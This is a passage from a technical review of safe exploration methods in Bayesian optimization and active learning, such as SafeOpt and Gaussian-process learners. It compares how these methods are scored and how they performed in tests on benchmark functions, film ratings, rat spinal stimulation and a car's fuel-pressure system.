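The learner has certified 414 of the 600 safe inputs, a coverage of 69 percent, and has wrongly excluded the other 31 percent. Of the inputs it certified, 1.4 percent are unsafe. Schillinger uses the medical terms sensitivity, for coverage, and specificity, for the share of unsafe inputs that the learner excludes. Specificity is 394 out of 400, or 98.5 percent.

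A coverage of 69 percent may be the best any learner could do from that seed set. If only 450 of the 600 safe inputs are reachable and all 414 are among them, the learner has found 92 percent of what it could reach. Sui and colleagues score SafeOpt against the reachable safe set in two of their tests. However, that set depends on the Lipschitz constant L, so a learner made very cautious by a large L can get a perfect score. In the earlier example with g(x) = 1 − x and grid points 0.05 apart, a learner with L = 10 that stops at 0.45 has covered its whole reachable set but less than half of the safe range.

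Specificity depends on how much unsafe space the user includes. Adding 1,000 obviously unsafe inputs to the example would raise specificity from 98.5 to 99.6 percent without changing the six errors. A learner that never leaves a safe seed set has a specificity of 100 percent.

These scores describe the set at the end of the run, but violations happen during the run. If the learner in the example measured at 25 certified inputs picked at random, it would commit 0.36 violations on average. Most learners tend to measure near the edge of the set, where wrongly certified inputs tend to lie, so the real number could be much higher. Counting violations also ignores their size. With a limit of 18 MPa, pressures of 18.1 and 24 MPa each count as one violation, but 24 MPa is much worse for the engine.

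Two other scores measure what the learner knows inside the safe set. One is the remaining uncertainty, usually the width of the widest confidence interval there. An engineer can calculate it without knowing g, but it comes from the same GP used to classify the inputs as safe. If the GP's length-scale is too long, the intervals are narrow even where the estimates are wrong.

The other is the error of the task model on safe test inputs. Schillinger divides the root mean square error by the mean of the measured outputs. This ratio depends on the scale's zero point. An error of 5 degrees is 10 percent of a mean of 50 °C, but 1.5 percent of the same temperature in kelvins. The test inputs should cover the whole safe region, because a learner that stayed close to its seed could have a very small error on the inputs it certified.

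Computing coverage exactly requires the true value of g at every input, which is available only in simulation. On a real machine, an engineer can estimate coverage by measuring test points on both sides of the limit, if the machine can survive the unsafe ones. Schillinger did this on a car's fuel system with 130 test points. His percentages are consistent with about 100 safe points and 30 unsafe ones. If so, misjudging one unsafe point changes the specificity by more than three percentage points.

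Some papers instead report the share of the whole input space that the learner certified as safe. Bottero and colleagues did so for their 100 random functions. This measure is enough to compare two methods on the same functions, but it does not show how much safe space either missed. Bottero and colleagues knew the true safe set for a simulated pendulum, and their learner eventually certified all of it.

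### How many measurements the theory requires

SafeOpt's guarantee gives a theoretical measure of progress. As described earlier, it holds once t/(β²γₜ) reaches C(N + 1)/ε², where N is the number of reachable inputs, C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²), and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the estimated safe set does not change. A reading at an input whose standard deviation is σ adds ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) to the information gain. If the prior variance is at most 1, this is at least σ² times ½ ln(1 + 1/s²). The total gain cannot exceed its maximum γₜ, so the squared interval widths, (2βσ)², add up to at most Cβ²γₜ. SafeOpt measures at the candidate with the widest interval, and the intervals only shrink, so after n readings in one stage the widest interval has a squared width of at most Cβ²γₜ/n. Its width falls below ε after about Cβ²γₜ/ε² readings, and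 then either the set grows or the learner has already certified everything reachable.

Each time the safe set grows, it gains at least one input, so there can be at most N growth stages. A final stage locates the maximum, so the bound is proportional to N + 1. This bound is very pessimistic because a real learner often certifies many inputs at once.

Halving ε quadruples the bound. The effect of noise is less regular:

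| Noise standard deviation s | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 35.9 |

C grows roughly with the noise variance when the noise is large, but reducing noise that is already small hardly lowers C. A much better sensor therefore improves the bound far less than it reduces the number of readings needed at a single input. A noisier sensor also lowers γₜ, which offsets part of the increase in C.

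Bottero and colleagues (2022) do not assume a Lipschitz constant L, and they settle for a weaker kind of convergence. They call the safe set explored to accuracy ε when σ²(x) is at most ε at every input in it. They explain that they do this because it is difficult to analyze how a GP generalizes from noisy readings, and so difficult to define a target set that does not depend on the particular run. SafeOpt avoids this problem because its original rule uses only L to certify new inputs.

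A learner could meet that condition with very low coverage. If it had certified only its seed input and measured there 100 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the variance there would be about 0.0025. The two accuracies are also on different scales, since one is a variance and SafeOpt's ε is the width of an interval. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an interval 0.4 wide with β = 2.

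### SafeOpt's three tests

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with Safe-UCB, which picks the input with the highest upper confidence bound among those certified as safe.

The first experiment used 100 random functions of two inputs, drawn from a GP and evaluated on a 50 × 50 grid. Each function had 100 different safe starting points, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The score was regret, the gap between the best value found so far and the best value safely reachable from the starting point. SafeOpt had a lower average regret than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because its selection rule did not favor low-valued inputs on the edge of the safe set. GP-UCB found values better than any that a safe learner could reach, which made its regret negative, so regret alone would rank this unsafe method first.

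Sui and colleagues plotted histograms of the measured values instead of counting violations, and described values below the threshold as very unlikely for both safe methods. They drew the test functions from the same GP that the learner used, and estimated L from other functions drawn from it. The theory does not explain why 100 rounds were enough. If 1,000 of the 2,500 grid points were reachable, with ε = 0.1, s = 0.1 and β = 2, the guarantee would apply only after about 690,000 × γₜ measurements.

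The film test used the MovieLens data set, with ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Sui and colleagues used some users' ratings to describe each film by 20 numbers, and then modeled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the learner could recommend only films that the user had rated. GP-UCB recommended a film rated below the threshold much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB did. If the run continued after a violation, GP-UCB covered nearly the whole reachable set, but the average rating of its recommendations was lower. SafeOpt covered slightly more of the reachable set than Safe-UCB, and both very rarely made an unsafe recommendation.

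In this test, a film's rating is the same every time the learner queries it. Repeating a measurement therefore gives no new information, unlike on a test bench, where averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise.

The spinal stimulation test used data from 351 stimulations of injured rats with 126 electrode configurations, or about three per configuration. Four numbers described the electrode positions. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB covered a large part of the reachable set. But Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to these data, and a physician starting with a new patient would not have such data. The test supports the exploration method given a good kernel, but gives little evidence about whether a learner could find that kernel safely.

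SafeOpt clearly beat Safe-UCB only on the random functions. On the film and rat data, the two had similar safety records and average values.

### Labels and a health signal on a real car

Schillinger's tests on the fuel system compare learning safety from labels, using ODCM's two-class classifier, with learning it from numerical values, using a GP fitted to the measured pressure. The car stood still in neutral, and the pressure limit was 25 MPa. Each method was limited to 25 points.

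Three of the points that ODCM measured were unsafe, and it correctly skipped three others. The safe active learner chose its own points by the entropy rule, with a required safety probability of 99 percent. The combined method used ODCM's list of points but replaced the classifier with the GP and lowered the required probability to 50 percent.

| | ODCM | Safe active learner | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
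| Unsafe measurements | 3 of 22 | 0.5 per run, averaged over two runs | not tested in a new run |
| Safe test points accepted | almost 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Unsafe test points rejected | 93% at its best, then lower | at least 96% | 97% |
| Model error | 4.8% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The safe active learner committed fewer violations, but the points it chose did not produce a better model of the pressure, as active learning is meant to do. This may be partly because the entropy rule tends to select points near the border. With only one or two runs per method, the difference of 1.3 percentage points in model error could also be due to chance.

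The classifier's accuracy did not rise steadily. After 20 measurements it rejected 93 percent of the unsafe test points, but a safe reading just inside the limit then pushed its boundary too far outward. Schillinger also tried adding 13 measurements near the estimated boundary. Seven were unsafe, most only slightly, and the extra measurements hardly reduced the model error.

The combined method has the best balance in the table, but Schillinger evaluated it on data that ODCM had already recorded. It wrongly skipped one safe point very close to the limit. The evaluation does not show how many violations the method would cause if it chose the measurements on a machine itself.

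Before the car test, he ran the safe active learner on a simulated version of the system to find out how to set the kernel parameters. In three versions, the learner fitted them to 5, 12 or 20 initial points from an area known to be safe, then kept them fixed. In the fourth, it had no initial points and refitted the parameters as it went. To keep its early steps cautious, he fixed the length-scales at a quarter of the input range for the first five points and capped them until the 20th. Each run had 25 points, including any initial ones, and the table shows averages over ten runs.

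| | 5 initial points | 12 initial points | 20 initial points | Refitted during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe measurements | 14.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Safe inputs accepted | 78% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Unsafe inputs rejected | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model error | 4.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With five initial points, almost three quarters of the 20 inputs the learner chose were unsafe. Yet by the end of the run, it rejected 96 percent of the unsafe inputs, because it had measured so many of them. Even the two versions with nearly perfect final scores committed about one violation per run.

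The simulator was a GP fitted to earlier measurements, so it suited the learner's model. On the real car, the refitting version's model error was 20 times as high as in simulation, though sensor noise in the real test data may account for some of the difference.

In the dynamic test, the learner steered the engine along ramps for five minutes, and each ramp needed only a 50 percent probability of being safe. Schillinger lowered the pressure limit to 18 MPa as a precaution. He reports one violation, with a peak of 18.1 MPa. Zimmer and colleagues reproduce the plot of this run and write that the pressure never exceeded 18 MPa, which contradicts the peak he reports. The violation of 0.1 MPa did not matter because the real limit was still 7 MPa away.

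The learner also spent 64 percent of the time waiting for its planning software, and 6 percent at a safe resting point. A violation rate per minute would therefore make it look more cautious than a rate per ramp. Its safety model, tested on one-second sections of other recordings, rejected at least 99 percent of the unsafe sections. It accepted up to 96 percent of the safe sections when the recording consisted of ramps, but only 85 percent when the inputs oscillated at changing speeds, a pattern the learner had not used while exploring.

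Schillinger's controller-tuning test on the same car gave each method 50 trials. Safe active learning and safe Bayesian optimization each tried two or three unsafe settings, all close to the boundary. The active learner found more of the safe region, and the optimizer found the better controller.

He also tried ODCM on a turbocharged engine, but a software error labeled every point after the first violation as unsafe. Test-bench time was too expensive to repeat the run, so he could not calculate any of the scores.

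### Evolutionary algorithms against Gaussian processes

Most papers compare a new GP method with other GP methods. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) included evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of settings, combine and randomly change the better ones, and test the results. These algorithms have no confidence intervals. One version adds a safety check called violation avoidance, which discards a new setting if the nearest setting tested so far was unsafe.

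They compared this version, and one without any safety check, with SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and variants of both that do not use L. All GP methods used β = 2. Each run had two inputs, two or ten safe seeds and 100 measurements, and they repeated every test 20 times.

One test function had a single peak and a threshold that made only 5 percent of the inputs safe. With ten seeds instead of two, most GP methods committed fewer violations because they started with a better model, while the evolutionary algorithms committed more because their larger population explored more widely. When any violation ended the run, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still reached the peak efficiently, but they had an advantage because Kim and colleagues calculated L from the true function.

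On a function with four peaks, the same way of choosing L kept SafeOpt and Safe-UCB from improving much on their seeds. The function is steepest, with a slope of about 244, in a corner of the input space far from the safe regions. At the higher of the two thresholds, even if the value at the second-highest peak were known exactly, only inputs within about 0.1 of it could be certified safe, in a space 10 units wide.

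Violation avoidance did much better on this function when violations had no consequences. With ten seeds split between two peaks, it found the highest of the four peaks by testing unsafe settings, even when unsafe gaps separated all four. When a run ended at its first violation, violation avoidance usually failed early and did very poorly, and the GP methods without L did best.

Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms could become safe optimizers. Their results support this only for users who can tolerate some violations. The evolutionary algorithms also improved when the threshold rose, even though a higher threshold leaves less safe space. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because every seed has to be safe, so a higher threshold gives the population better settings to start from. Changing the threshold therefore changed both the size of the safe space and the quality of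 the seeds.

### Real limits and invented ones

Few of these tests used a limit that would matter outside the experiment.

| Test | Safety threshold | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, random functions | a chosen function value | invented for the test |
| SafeOpt, films | the mean of all ratings | invented for the test |
| SafeOpt, spinal stimulation | a muscle response, value not stated | medical motive, but no stated medical limit |
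| Fuel system, single points | 25 MPa | the system's maximum permitted pressure |
| Fuel system, ramps | 18 MPa | lowered as a precaution |
| Evolutionary benchmark | the 65th, 75th or 95th percentile of the function's values | invented for the test |
| Bottero and colleagues, simulated pendulum | a maximum angular velocity | chosen for the simulation |

An invented threshold lets researchers choose how hard the problem is. Setting it at a percentile of the function's values, for example, fixes the share of safe inputs exactly. But this can place the limit where the function is much steeper or flatter than a real machine would be near its limit, which affects how far a learner can explore and how large its violations are. Lowering a real machine's limit reduces the risk while still testing the machine's own behavior, although the machine may behave differently at 18 MPa than at 25 MPa.

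### The record on hardware up to 2026

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers directly on hardware. Sixteen of them used safe exploration. By the review's categories, six of these used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five used industrial or process systems, including a free-electron laser. None of the 17 medical studies used safe exploration, although medical treatment is one of the standard reasons given for developing these methods. One of the medical studies used ordinary Bayesian optimization to select nerve-stimulation patterns.

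Three of the 16 studies date from 2025 and cover a motion system for the semiconductor industry, a miniature race car and an electric motor. The review classifies these studies but does not report their violations, so it shows that use is spreading but not how safe that use has been.

The new algorithms from 2025 and 2026 that tuned a real Furuta pendulum, described earlier, had no violations in 30 and 20 rounds, respectively. If each measurement carried the same independent risk, 30 rounds without a violation would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 9.5 percent per measurement, and 20 rounds would rule out only risks above about 14 percent. Ruling out risks above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 measurements without a violation.

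These records are hard to compare because there are few shared test problems. Stenger and colleagues have begun a public collection with 34 variants of two control tasks, a pole on a cart and a set of connected tanks. Their scoring advice, which is mainly for tuning without safety limits, is to report the median and the middle half of the results over many runs. That summary would be misleading for violations, because if 4 percent of runs contain one, the median and upper quartile are both zero. A paper should therefore also report the share of runs with at least one violation and the size of the worst violation.
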